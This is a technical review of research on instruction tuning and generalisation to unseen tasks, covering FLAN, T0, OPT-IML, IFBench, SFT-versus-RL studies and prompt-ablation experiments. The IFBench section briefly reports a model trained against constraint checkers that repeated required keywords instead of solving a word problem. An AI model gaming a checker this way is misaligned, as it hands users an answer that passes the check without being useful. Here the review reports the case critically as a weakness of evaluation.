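For OPT-IML, Iyer and colleagues combined eight collections into a still larger pool of 1,991 tasks, trained Meta's OPT models on about 1,500 of them, and tested the models on the earlier projects' benchmarks. On 15 datasets from the FLAN study, the 175-billion-parameter version's zero-shot score rose from 40.6% to 65.7%, slightly above FLAN's 62.3%. On T0's benchmark, its published average rose from 46.5 to 53.2. Two of the twelve datasets in that average, both about social bias, belong to categories that OPT-IML had trained on. Without them, the average rises from 41.9 to 53.1, compared with 53.8 for T0, a much smaller model.

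Iyer and colleagues report that Google tuned PaLM (to produce Flan-PaLM) and T5 on about 1,800 tasks and made impressive gains on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They also report that OPT-IML did worse on both benchmarks despite similar training. However, they classify MMLU as only "partially supervised", because the training data contain other question-answering datasets. A higher MMLU score after this kind of training therefore shows transfer to new questions and subjects more than to a new type of task.

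A further study added language as another kind of novelty. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, extended the P3 collection to 46 languages. They used it to tune BLOOM, which has up to 176 billion parameters, and mT5, with up to 13 billion. The tuned models are BLOOMZ and mT0. Inference, coreference and sentence completion were again the held-out tasks. With English prompts, the largest models scored as follows, averaged over languages:

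| Held-out task | Chance | BLOOMZ | mT0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 33% | 53.0% | 48.2% |
| Sentence completion (XCOPA) | 50% | 72.5% | 81.4% |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 50% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| Coreference (XWinograd) | 50% | 60.1% | 70.5% |

Untuned BLOOM was close to chance on all three types of task. Tuning on English data alone also raised its scores in other languages, by more than half on sentence completion. BLOOMZ even improved on inference in languages that its developers had not meant to include, such as Thai. In a sample of BLOOM's pretraining text, 0.006% was Thai, which would mean about 20 million tokens in the full corpus. Sutawika and colleagues call these languages "never intentionally seen" rather than unseen.

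All five projects for which base-model scores are available found gains over the base model:

| Tuned model | What the score covers | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 137B | 15 datasets, accuracy | 52.5 | 62.3 |
| T0, 11B | 11 datasets, average of median accuracies | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 119 English tasks, ROUGE-L | 30.2 | 62.0 |
| OPT-IML, 175B | The same 15 datasets as FLAN, accuracy | 40.6 | 65.7 |
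| BLOOMZ, 176B | Inference in many languages, accuracy | near 33 | 53.0 |

Only the FLAN and OPT-IML rows use the same datasets, and their base models differ. The agreement across different models and collections is still strong evidence that tuning on some tasks helps with others, but it is not evidence about calibration. Where a study ranks the permitted answers, a model gets the same score whether it gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 or 0.99, as long as that answer ranks first.

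### How much the prompt moves the score

The size of a gain depends heavily on the prompts. Iyer and colleagues happened to test StoryCloze in two ways, and the results are very different:

| Prompts for StoryCloze | OPT 175B | OPT-IML 175B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, refined for base models | 82.9% | 83.3% | 0.4 |
| Average over prompts by many contributors | 57.0% | 95.0% | 38.0 |

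The base model was as good as the tuned one when given a carefully chosen prompt, but not far above chance with ordinary prompts. Iyer and colleagues suggest that for tasks like this, the benefit of instruction tuning is that users no longer need to search for a good prompt. That is useful in practice, but it is a smaller claim than saying that tuning improved the model's ability to understand stories by 38 points.

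GPT-3 was just as sensitive to the prompt. Webson and colleagues ran it on RTE with ten prompts. The one from the original GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the other nine scored close to chance. A published GPT-3 score therefore probably comes from a prompt that suited the model.

Researchers can report a tuned model's average score over templates or the score of its best template. On CB, a small inference dataset, FLAN averaged 64.1%, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points between templates. The best template on the development set reached 83.9%. CB has only 56 validation examples, so each one changes the score by almost two points. On WNLI, another inference dataset, the average was 61.0% and the chosen template scored 74.6%. Choosing a template this way requires labelled examples, which a user with a truly new task would not have.

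Webson and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the median over all their prompts, and Sutawika and colleagues took the median of five prompts picked at random. Using the median fits the idea of a zero-shot test better, but it also favours tuned models, since a base model does badly with prompts that nobody has adapted to it. This probably explains why BLOOM was near chance.

Even a tuned model may depend on a familiar style of prompt. T0 scored 32.3 on Wang and colleagues' English tasks, barely above the 30.2 of its untuned base model. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long task definitions were too unlike T0's training prompts. Conversely, the multilingual Tk-Instruct did much worse than mT0, a model of the same size, on the more conversational prompts that Sutawika and colleagues used. A test on held-out tasks usually keeps the prompt style of the training data, so it can overstate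 how well a model will handle instructions written by someone else.

When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions from HellaSwag and presented the test as plain text to continue, T0's score rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, about the same as FLAN's. T0 could therefore do the task better than its score with instructions indicated.

### Whether the test was really new

Researchers can keep a task out of instruction tuning, but it may still have appeared in the base model's pretraining data (contamination). Wei and colleagues searched FLAN's pretraining text for sequences, usually of about 13 words, that also occurred in the test examples. They then scored the model on the "clean" examples, which had no such overlap. If memorised answers had raised the scores, the model should have done worse on these examples. They found no such pattern across the datasets, though scores on the clean examples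 were slightly lower for PIQA and ReCoRD, two tests that resemble text completion.

For some datasets this check has little power. Only 14 of the 1,000 examples in the first part of ANLI were clean, as were 61 of 9,536 in DROP, a reading-comprehension test. In both, the overlaps were almost always in the background passage rather than in the question or the statement to judge, which makes memorised answers less likely. Webson and colleagues ran a similar search for T0 and found matches for 9% of HellaSwag examples and for 5% of the statements to be judged in RTE, many of them simple facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". A search for identical wording will also miss test questions that are paraphrased or translated in the pretraining data.

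Contamination affects a comparison between a tuned model and its own base model less than one between FLAN and GPT-3, because the tuned and base models have had the same pretraining. Even so, its effect doesn't cancel out completely, since instruction tuning could make it easier for a prompt to elicit a memorised answer.

Searching for test examples also can't settle whether a base model has already trained on a task. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, so a base model effectively trains on question answering before instruction tuning. They think such material plays a large part in the zero-shot abilities of base models. If so, "unseen" in these studies means only that the task was missing from instruction tuning. The results can't show that a model acquired a new skill from an instruction, because it may only have learned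 to apply skills from pretraining on request.

The borders between clusters are also uncertain, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective. When they tested FLAN on inference, its training still included reading-comprehension datasets such as BoolQ, where answering yes-or-no questions about a passage is similar to deciding whether a statement follows from it. Webson and colleagues had the same problem with question answering, which is so broad that some of its datasets contain inference or coreference questions. They considered it impractical to search every dataset for them. Stricter borders would probably lower the measured gains, but none of these studies measured by how much.

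### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders who test a released model today usually can't choose its training tasks and often don't know them, so they have to write a test that the training data are unlikely to contain. Much of this work now concerns constraints within a request, such as a word limit or a required format, rather than whole types of task.

The best-known test, IFEval, has about 540 prompts built from 25 types of constraint, each of which a short computer program can check. Developers soon began generating training data aimed at it, and by 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned these 25 constraints without learning to follow constraints in general. Their test, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements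 to questions. They added these constraints to 300 real user prompts held back from the public release of a chat dataset.

Scores were much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B scored 72.8% on IFEval and 20.7% on IFBench after instruction tuning alone, and 82.4% and 28.9% after all of its post-training. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. A model that had never trained on either set could also show a gap, so the gap overstates the overfitting by an unknown amount.

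Their controlled experiments are more informative. In one, they trained models on the test's constraints but with different numbers, for example a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models did consistently worse than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better. In another experiment, they left out one category of constraints at a time, much as Wei and colleagues had done with clusters. Removing length or keyword constraints hurt IFEval scores most, while removing those on capital letters or format made almost no difference.

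Training on more varied constraints did carry over to new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further constraints for training and combined them with those from IFEval. Training the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B on this combined set, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, raised its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Because the method was reinforcement learning, the result is evidence about post-training in general and not about instruction tuning. In *VerIF* (2025), reinforcement learning on five types of constraint also improved most of the types in IFEval, including some outside the training set, though the trained types gained more.

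The training lowered the general quality of the Tülu model's answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, a model responded to a word problem about flower prices by repeating the required keywords without solving it. A program that checks only the constraints can't detect this, so a high score on that check doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

Researchers still use IFEval and IFBench. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) evaluates models on both, and adds FollowBench, in which another language model judges constraints that a program can't check. Pyatkin and colleagues published IFBench's constraints and the code that checks them, so developers can now train on those constraints too. A high IFBench score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it was when the test was new.

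## Experiments that vary the tasks, the data and the model size

Comparing a tuned model with its base model can show that instruction tuning helped, but not which part of the training was responsible. To find out, researchers vary one factor at a time, such as the number of tasks, the order of the examples or the size of the model.

### More task clusters and larger models

Wei and colleagues held out the task clusters for inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, in which the model answers without a passage to read. They trained versions of FLAN on one to seven of the other clusters, adding those with the most datasets first. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Each new cluster also added datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of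 the number of datasets. It can't rank the clusters either, because the team tried only one order, and sentiment analysis might have helped more if it had come first.

Wei and colleagues used the same split to test the effect of model size, with five models from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Tuning clearly improved scores on the held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered them for those with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

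Later work at Google found that instruction tuning can help small models generalise, whereas it had hurt them in FLAN. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Chung, Hou and colleagues tuned T5 models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and the resulting Flan-T5 models improved on held-out benchmarks at every size. The reason for the difference is less clear, because Flan-T5 also had a different architecture, different pretraining and far more training tasks than FLAN.

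Size may still matter when the training answers are hard to learn from. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models of several sizes on the same mathematics problems with long worked solutions. The stronger models also improved in other areas, such as science and programming. The weaker ones gained little or got worse, even in mathematics, and tended to write longer answers. Ren and colleagues think the weaker models copied the appearance of careful reasoning without learning habits such as checking a step and backtracking.

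### How many different instructions a model needs

Adding a task to a real collection changes many things at once, including the subject matter, the answer format and the amount of data. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this by using an artificial task in which every instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of letters. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi", because the model must replace only the first match.

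They trained small transformers from scratch, always on a million examples, and varied how many different rules those examples covered. With $I$ rules and $S$ strings per rule,

$$I \times S = 10^6$$

so more rules meant fewer examples of each. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, although they had seen each rule more than 3,000 times. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules.

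In a variant of the experiment, some rules did not apply to the string, and the model had to return it unchanged. Models trained on few rules learned to return every string unchanged, which was correct only when there was nothing to replace.

The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. Zhang and colleagues restricted the training rules to strings with a pattern, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) or mirrored blocks (abccba). Models trained on only one pattern scored zero on less restricted rules, and combining the first two patterns did not help. Models trained on all three patterns, with more than 500 rules, began to generalise to rules without any pattern.

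When the researchers made the number of examples per rule as uneven as in real collections, models trained on 1,000 rules did much worse, probably because many rules then had almost no examples. Models trained on 10,000 or more rules were hardly affected.

These results are clean, but generalising to a new rewriting rule is a much smaller step than generalising to a new type of task. Every rule uses the same operation, replacing one string with another, so "iss → art" is closer to a new input than to a new task cluster. The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 are also specific to this task and these small models, and are not estimates of how many tasks an assistant needs.

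The researchers also tested pretrained models, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters. More varied instructions again improved results on new words, and with few instructions the model solved only the cases where nothing needed changing. At 9,000 instructions, results got worse when the data was halved unevenly across the instructions, but not when it was halved evenly.

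Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, extended the work to real instruction data. One experiment started with 20,000 programming examples and replaced some of them with general requests from Alpaca. The score is the average over four versions of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP:

| Training data for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20,000 programming examples | 64.2 |
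| 18,000 programming, 2,000 Alpaca | 67.1 |
| 15,000 programming, 5,000 Alpaca | 64.5 |
| 75,000 programming examples | 66.4 |

Including a small share of general requests helped more than nearly quadrupling the programming data did, but a larger share removed most of the benefit. The differences are small, and nearly all of the 2.9-point gain came from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. Scores on MBPP hardly changed.

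In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, programming and logic problems, and mixed in more general data:

| Training data for Mistral 7B | Instruction following (IFEval) | Average without instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 Alpaca | 36.4 | 51.5 |
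| 80,000 UltraInteract | 24.7 | 51.6 |

They conclude that variety matters more than quantity. This is clearly true for instruction following, where four times as much UltraInteract data brought no improvement. On the other benchmarks, the mixture with Alpaca did about as well as four times as many UltraInteract examples, so variety reduced the amount of data needed but did not raise the score further. Variety did not always help, since adding 20,000 Alpaca examples to 40,000 from UltraInteract gave 47.9 on these benchmarks, compared with 50.4 for 60,000 from UltraInteract alone.

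### How few examples are enough

Zhang and colleagues' small transformers had to learn the rewriting operation itself, whereas a pretrained model already has many skills, and a very small amount of tuning can be enough to bring them out. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on three task collections, using 16 examples per step and saving a checkpoint every ten steps. On Super-NaturalInstructions, scores on unseen tasks, which measure overlap with the reference answers, rose from about 15 to over 35 by the first checkpoint, after 160 examples. The loss on unseen tasks reached its lowest point within 50 steps, or 800 examples, on all three collections.

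A model trained on 160 examples is more likely to have learned to answer the request and stop than to have learned many new skills. That would fit FLAN's results on tasks where a few examples in the prompt had helped the base model almost as much as tuning. However, the prompts that He and colleagues used for Super-NaturalInstructions already included two solved examples each, so the early jump must have come from something those examples did not provide.

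The best-known argument for small datasets is LIMA (2023), which tuned a model on only about a thousand examples. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) sums up LIMA's lesson by calling supervised fine-tuning a "format teacher" that adapts the style of the answers and relies on pretraining for the abilities behind them. LIMA helped shift attention from dataset size to quality, but today it is mainly of historical interest. Tülu 3 used almost a thousand times as many instruction examples, and many recent mixtures include long worked reasoning, which takes more training to learn.

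In Ren and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B-Base improved a lot in mathematics after one pass through about 20,000 worked solutions, but it improved little in other areas and followed instructions less well than before. Over eight passes, most of the other scores fell at first, then rose above those of the base model. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 44.1% to 63.3%.

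Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones when the number of steps and the batch size were fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. This does not necessarily contradict the findings on diversity, because the examples were all mathematics problems with long solutions, so a larger set added less variety than new types of task would have. When both sets had eight passes, so that each example was seen equally often, 20,000 examples gave better results than 2,500.

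### Similar examples and the order of training

He and colleagues went on to ask which examples cause the improvement. They used Flan-mini, a smaller collection drawn from the Flan data, P3 and several sets of chatbot data. It has 1,825 tasks, of which they chose 1,600 at random for training and kept 225 for testing. They trained Llama 2 7B on at most 20 examples per training task, in three different orders:

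- The random order shuffled all the examples.
- The round-robin order took one example from each task in turn.
- The clustered order finished all the examples of one task before starting the next.

The random and round-robin orders produced similar loss curves. With the clustered order, the loss on some test tasks stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly, in one case at step 150 and in others at steps 400 and 450. The model trained on only about eight tasks between two checkpoints in this order, so a few training tasks must have caused each drop.

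To look for a pattern, He and colleagues used a small language model to convert each example into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the similarity of two examples with vectors $A$ and $B$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

The value is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. The sudden drops in loss tended to occur when the model was first trained on an example very similar to one in the test set.

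They then ranked the training examples by their similarity to the test set, combining the average similarity with the similarity to the closest test example. Training on the nearest examples first made the test loss fall quickly to a low level. Training on the farthest first was worse than training in random order. Ranking individual examples worked better than ranking whole tasks, which suggests that the labels people give to tasks are only a rough guide to which training data helps.

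This ranking can favour training examples that are close to the test set on average but not close to any particular test example, so He and colleagues developed a second method. It picks the nearest remaining training example for each test example, puts these into a first group, and repeats the process to form further groups. Nearest-first order again did best, both on Flan-mini and on two sets of ordinary chatbot conversations.

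In a final comparison, one model was trained only on distant examples and another on distant examples followed by similar ones. Their losses were alike until about step 950, when the second model reached the similar examples and its loss fell further.

He and colleagues conclude that "zero-shot" generalisation happens because the model has trained on examples much like those in the test. The reordering experiments are good evidence that similar examples help, since only the order of the data changed. But there are several reasons to doubt the stronger claim that similarity explains the whole effect.

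The way the tasks were divided matters most. A random split of 1,825 tasks can put translation from Polish to Portuguese in the test set and translation between other languages in the training set. It can even put two tasks made from the same dataset on opposite sides of the split. In *OPT-IML*'s terms, many of the test tasks may be only "partially supervised", and a model could easily learn them from similar training tasks. FLAN's inference test was much stricter because it left both the inference data and the paraphrase data out of training.

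The similarity measure also includes the answers. If two examples both end in "(2) yes", their vectors become more alike. Training on one then lowers the loss on the other's answer, whether or not the model can do the task. Better-calibrated probabilities can also lower the loss without making more answers correct. The experiment would be more convincing if it measured similarity on the instructions alone and scored accuracy as well as loss.

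The learning rate schedule could also explain part of the advantage of early exposure. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally shrinks it towards zero by the end of a run, so in farthest-first order the most useful examples arrive when each one can change the model least. This would not explain the late fall in loss at step 950.

Finally, the evidence for individual tasks is weak. Each test task had at most five examples, and when He and colleagues drew a different sample, at least one of the sudden drops disappeared. They ran only a few experiments, all on one model, and acknowledge that this may have biased their conclusions. Similar training data clearly speed up learning, but these experiments do not show how much a model can learn from dissimilar data.

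### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Chu and colleagues made the case that supervised fine-tuning generalises badly. They used two tasks whose rules they could change:

- In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values into an expression equal to 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13.
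- In V-IRL, the model follows directions through a city. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left".

The prompt stated the rule each time. Chu and colleagues started from one checkpoint of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B that had already had some supervised training, then continued with either more supervised training or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. With the tasks given as text, the scores under the new rules were:

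| Task under the new rule | Starting checkpoint | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| V-IRL, steps correct | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

They concluded that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Performance on V-IRL collapsed to 1.3%, which is worse than a model would do by ignoring the map and guessing among a handful of directions. This suggests that the model kept using compass words when the prompt asked for something else.

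Reinforcement learning failed completely when Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, because the model's answers were too long and disorganised to earn rewards. It also could not restore the performance of a checkpoint that had received too much supervised training. Its advantage depended partly on a program that checked each attempt and let the model try again. The GeneralPoints score under the new rule rose by 6.0 points with ten checks, but by only 0.5 with one.

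Chu and colleagues trained on one task with one fixed rule, whereas the task collections used for instruction tuning have varied instructions by design. Because the rule never changed in their training data, a model could ignore it in the prompt and still get every answer right.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, showed that this happened, using GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After supervised training with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but none when the prompt replaced the commands with numbers or letters. The researchers then kept the new prompt but counted only the old commands as valid. The model solved 93% of the puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the prompt's instructions to use the new commands.

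The remedy was to vary the prompt. When each training example used four random words for the directions, success with unfamiliar commands rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. For GeneralPoints, Lin and colleagues varied the values of the face cards, and also tried training answers with worked reasoning:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Rule from training (all 10) | All face cards 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 |
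|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts removed most of the gap when face cards counted as 5, but made almost no difference on the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. That rule needs numbers above 10, which never occurred in training, so a model must both follow a new instruction and do unfamiliar arithmetic. Worked reasoning closed the gap on that rule.

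Lin and colleagues took the solutions with worked reasoning from a model they had trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. Their result therefore shows that supervised training can pass on a general method, but not that supervised training would have found one without reinforcement learning. They also picked each model's best checkpoint by its average score on the test conditions, so the absolute scores are probably too high.

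Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that such comparisons are also unbalanced in the amount of data. In their reinforcement learning runs, the model generated eight answers to each mathematics problem, while a typical supervised dataset has one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training with one correct answer per problem did worse than this. With about 138,000 answers, as many as in reinforcement learning, it did as well or better, even though some 98,000 of those answers were wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps.

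The best mixture took 90% of its answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, so here, too, supervised training used the results of reinforcement learning. Some scores reflect answer format as much as reasoning. After training on the larger model's answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Random guessing would give around 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most responses.

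Other explanations focus on the data too. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that process images and text. They attributed the better generalisation of reinforcement learning to the way it implicitly favours examples of medium difficulty. Ren and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions of uneven quality lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training it instead on verified solutions with long reasoning raised the score to 55.1%.

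These experiments refute the claim that supervised training can only memorise. They do not show that it is equivalent to reinforcement learning, since the strongest supervised results depend on answers from models trained with reinforcement learning. Developers rarely have to choose between the two. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that some alternatives seemed better than using one method after the other partly because of bugs in training software. With the bugs fixed, plain supervised training followed by reinforcement learning did best.

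### From memorising to generalising in small transformers

Researchers can define memorising and generalising exactly in experiments with small transformers. In these experiments, the model learns each task only from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used tasks such as predicting the colour of the next ball from an urn after seeing a series of draws. Each urn has its own proportions of colours and is one task.

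They compared the model with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor $M$ assumes that the draws come from one of the urns in the training data, and the generalising predictor $G$ allows for any possible urn:

$$M(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \sum_{w \in \text{training}} p(w \mid s_{<i})\, f_w(s_i) \qquad G(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \int p(w \mid s_{<i})\, f_w(s_i)\, dw$$

Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the balls drawn so far, $f_w(s_i)$ is the probability of drawing $s_i$ next if the urn is $w$, and $p(w \mid s_{<i})$ is the probability that the urn is $w$ given the draws so far.

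Suppose training included only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and a new urn yields 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorising predictor treats the new urn as the 80% urn and gives red a probability of 0.80. The generalising predictor, if it starts with every proportion equally likely, gives $(60+1)/(100+2)$, or about 0.60.

With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor. As the number of tasks grew, they switched to behaving like the generalising one. For intermediate numbers of tasks, they generalised at first and began memorising after longer training. This delay grew faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both changes by a trade-off. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but the model must store every task, so the memorising solution becomes more complex as tasks are added. The generalising solution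 is simpler and easier to learn first.

The number of tasks is only one side of diversity. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied how widely the tasks are spread. Their transformers saw pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule,

$$y_i = w \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, and had to predict the next output. The task is the vector $w$, which points from the centre of a ten-dimensional sphere to somewhere on its surface. The researchers took all training tasks from within a certain angle of one fixed direction, and then tested the models on the whole sphere.

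When the training tasks were limited to angles of less than about 120 degrees from the fixed direction, the models were accurate only on tasks from that region. When the limit was above 120 degrees, they were about equally accurate on tasks from the whole sphere, although the training data still left out part of it. With noisy outputs, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

Goddard and colleagues then varied both the number of tasks and how widely they were spread, using 480 models. Models given few tasks learned only those tasks. Models given many tasks from a narrow region could also solve new tasks from that region, but solving new tasks from anywhere required many widely spread tasks. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a large number of rules of one kind was not enough.

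The result also counts against a simple version of He and colleagues' conclusion, that a model generalises only through closeness to its training tasks. If that were true, the model's errors should have grown steadily with distance from those tasks, but they did not above 120 degrees.

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that a simplified transformer can generalise to any task that is a combination of the directions covered in training, even if no training task came close to it. The model fails on tasks that involve a new direction. This can't fully explain the 120-degree threshold, because even a narrow region of a sphere contains enough different directions to build all the others.

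These results may not apply to large language models. The small transformers started with random weights, whereas pretraining exposes a large model to a huge variety of tasks, so it may already be past any such transition before instruction tuning begins. That would explain how 160 examples could make such a difference to Llama 2 7B. The small models' tasks also differ only in a few numbers. An angle measures exactly how far apart two linear rules are, but there is no comparable measure of the distance between translation and summarisation.

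The sharp transition has no clear counterpart in FLAN, whose scores rose gradually as Wei and colleagues added clusters. The return to memorising may have a parallel in work by Ren and colleagues. When they trained for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, scores fell both outside mathematics and on new mathematics problems. The model may have started to memorise its training solutions, although general damage from such aggressive training would produce the same pattern. Kwon and colleagues also cite evidence that in-context learning on language data mostly succeeds on tasks like those in training, which is less encouraging than the results on linear rules.

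## Experiments that alter or remove the instructions

A model trained on instructions might learn to follow them, or it might only learn what answers usually look like. To find out which, researchers have removed the instructions from the training data, replaced them with misleading ones or scrambled their words. If a model does just as well afterwards, it can't have learned much from the parts they removed or changed.

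### Training FLAN without instructions

Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether FLAN's gains came simply from training on many tasks at once, whatever the wording. They trained one version on inputs and outputs alone, so that a translation example was just "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." For another version, they put only the name of the task and dataset before each input, as in "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs." The scores on held-out clusters were:

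| Prompts in training | Prompts in the test | Inference | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

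The untuned base model averages about 38.5 on the same datasets with the prompts written for GPT-3, so the model trained on inputs only did no better. The model trained with dataset names gained about eight points, half as much as FLAN did.

On the inference tasks, however, the model that used dataset names in both training and testing beat FLAN. Its lead comes from CB, which has only 56 validation examples. It scored 83.9 on CB and FLAN scored 64.1. If their CB scores were equal, the two models would be level on inference.

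The comparison is a little unfair to the model trained on inputs only. Wei and colleagues had to test it with instructions, because the inputs alone would not identify the task, but its training had included no prompts of that kind. Testing the model trained with dataset names on prompts that also use dataset names avoids this mismatch, but the name of an unfamiliar dataset describes the task poorly.

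Varying the wording of the instructions mattered much less than including instructions at all. Training with one, four or ten templates per dataset made little difference, and none once each cluster had four datasets.

### Misleading and irrelevant prompts

If a model relies on its instructions, a wrong instruction should lower its accuracy. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this on the inference dataset RTE in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They wrote more than 30 templates, some with the right question, some with a question about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, and some with only an irrelevant remark.

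Without solved examples, only the T0 models did much better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did better with proper instructions than with irrelevant or wildly misleading ones, but not better than with mildly misleading ones, such as a question about paraphrase. Only T0++, a version trained on more datasets, did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind.

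Even T0++ scored 78% on RTE when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered this question would say yes every time and score 52.7%. When a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction, T0++ scored 72%.

Webson and Pavlick also fine-tuned several models on 4 to 256 labelled examples, and found that the models learned as quickly with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. GPT-3 showed the same pattern with 16 solved examples in its prompt. These results are weaker evidence than the zero-shot ones, because a model can infer the task from labelled examples whatever the instruction is.

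The choice of answer words affected how fast the models learned far more than the instruction did. When the models had to answer "cat" for yes and "dog" for no, they learned much more slowly. T0 learned faster from a misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

The models did far worse when only the two sentences remained, so they were using at least some of the rest of the prompt. They might have been guessing the most likely task from the whole prompt. Two related sentences and a yes-or-no answer suggest an inference question, even if the words between them make no sense. This would explain the high scores, but it would also mean that the models were not following the prompt's instructions.

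### How much of the gain comes from the answer format

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the instructions during training as well as testing. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, whose prompts contain a full task definition and solved examples.

In one experiment, researchers cut each task definition down to its list of permitted labels. For example, one task has the model read a short story with two possible middle sentences and pick the one that makes the story implausible. The shortened definition was "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks without a fixed set of labels, they removed the definition. A model trained and tested this way did almost as well as one given the full definitions.

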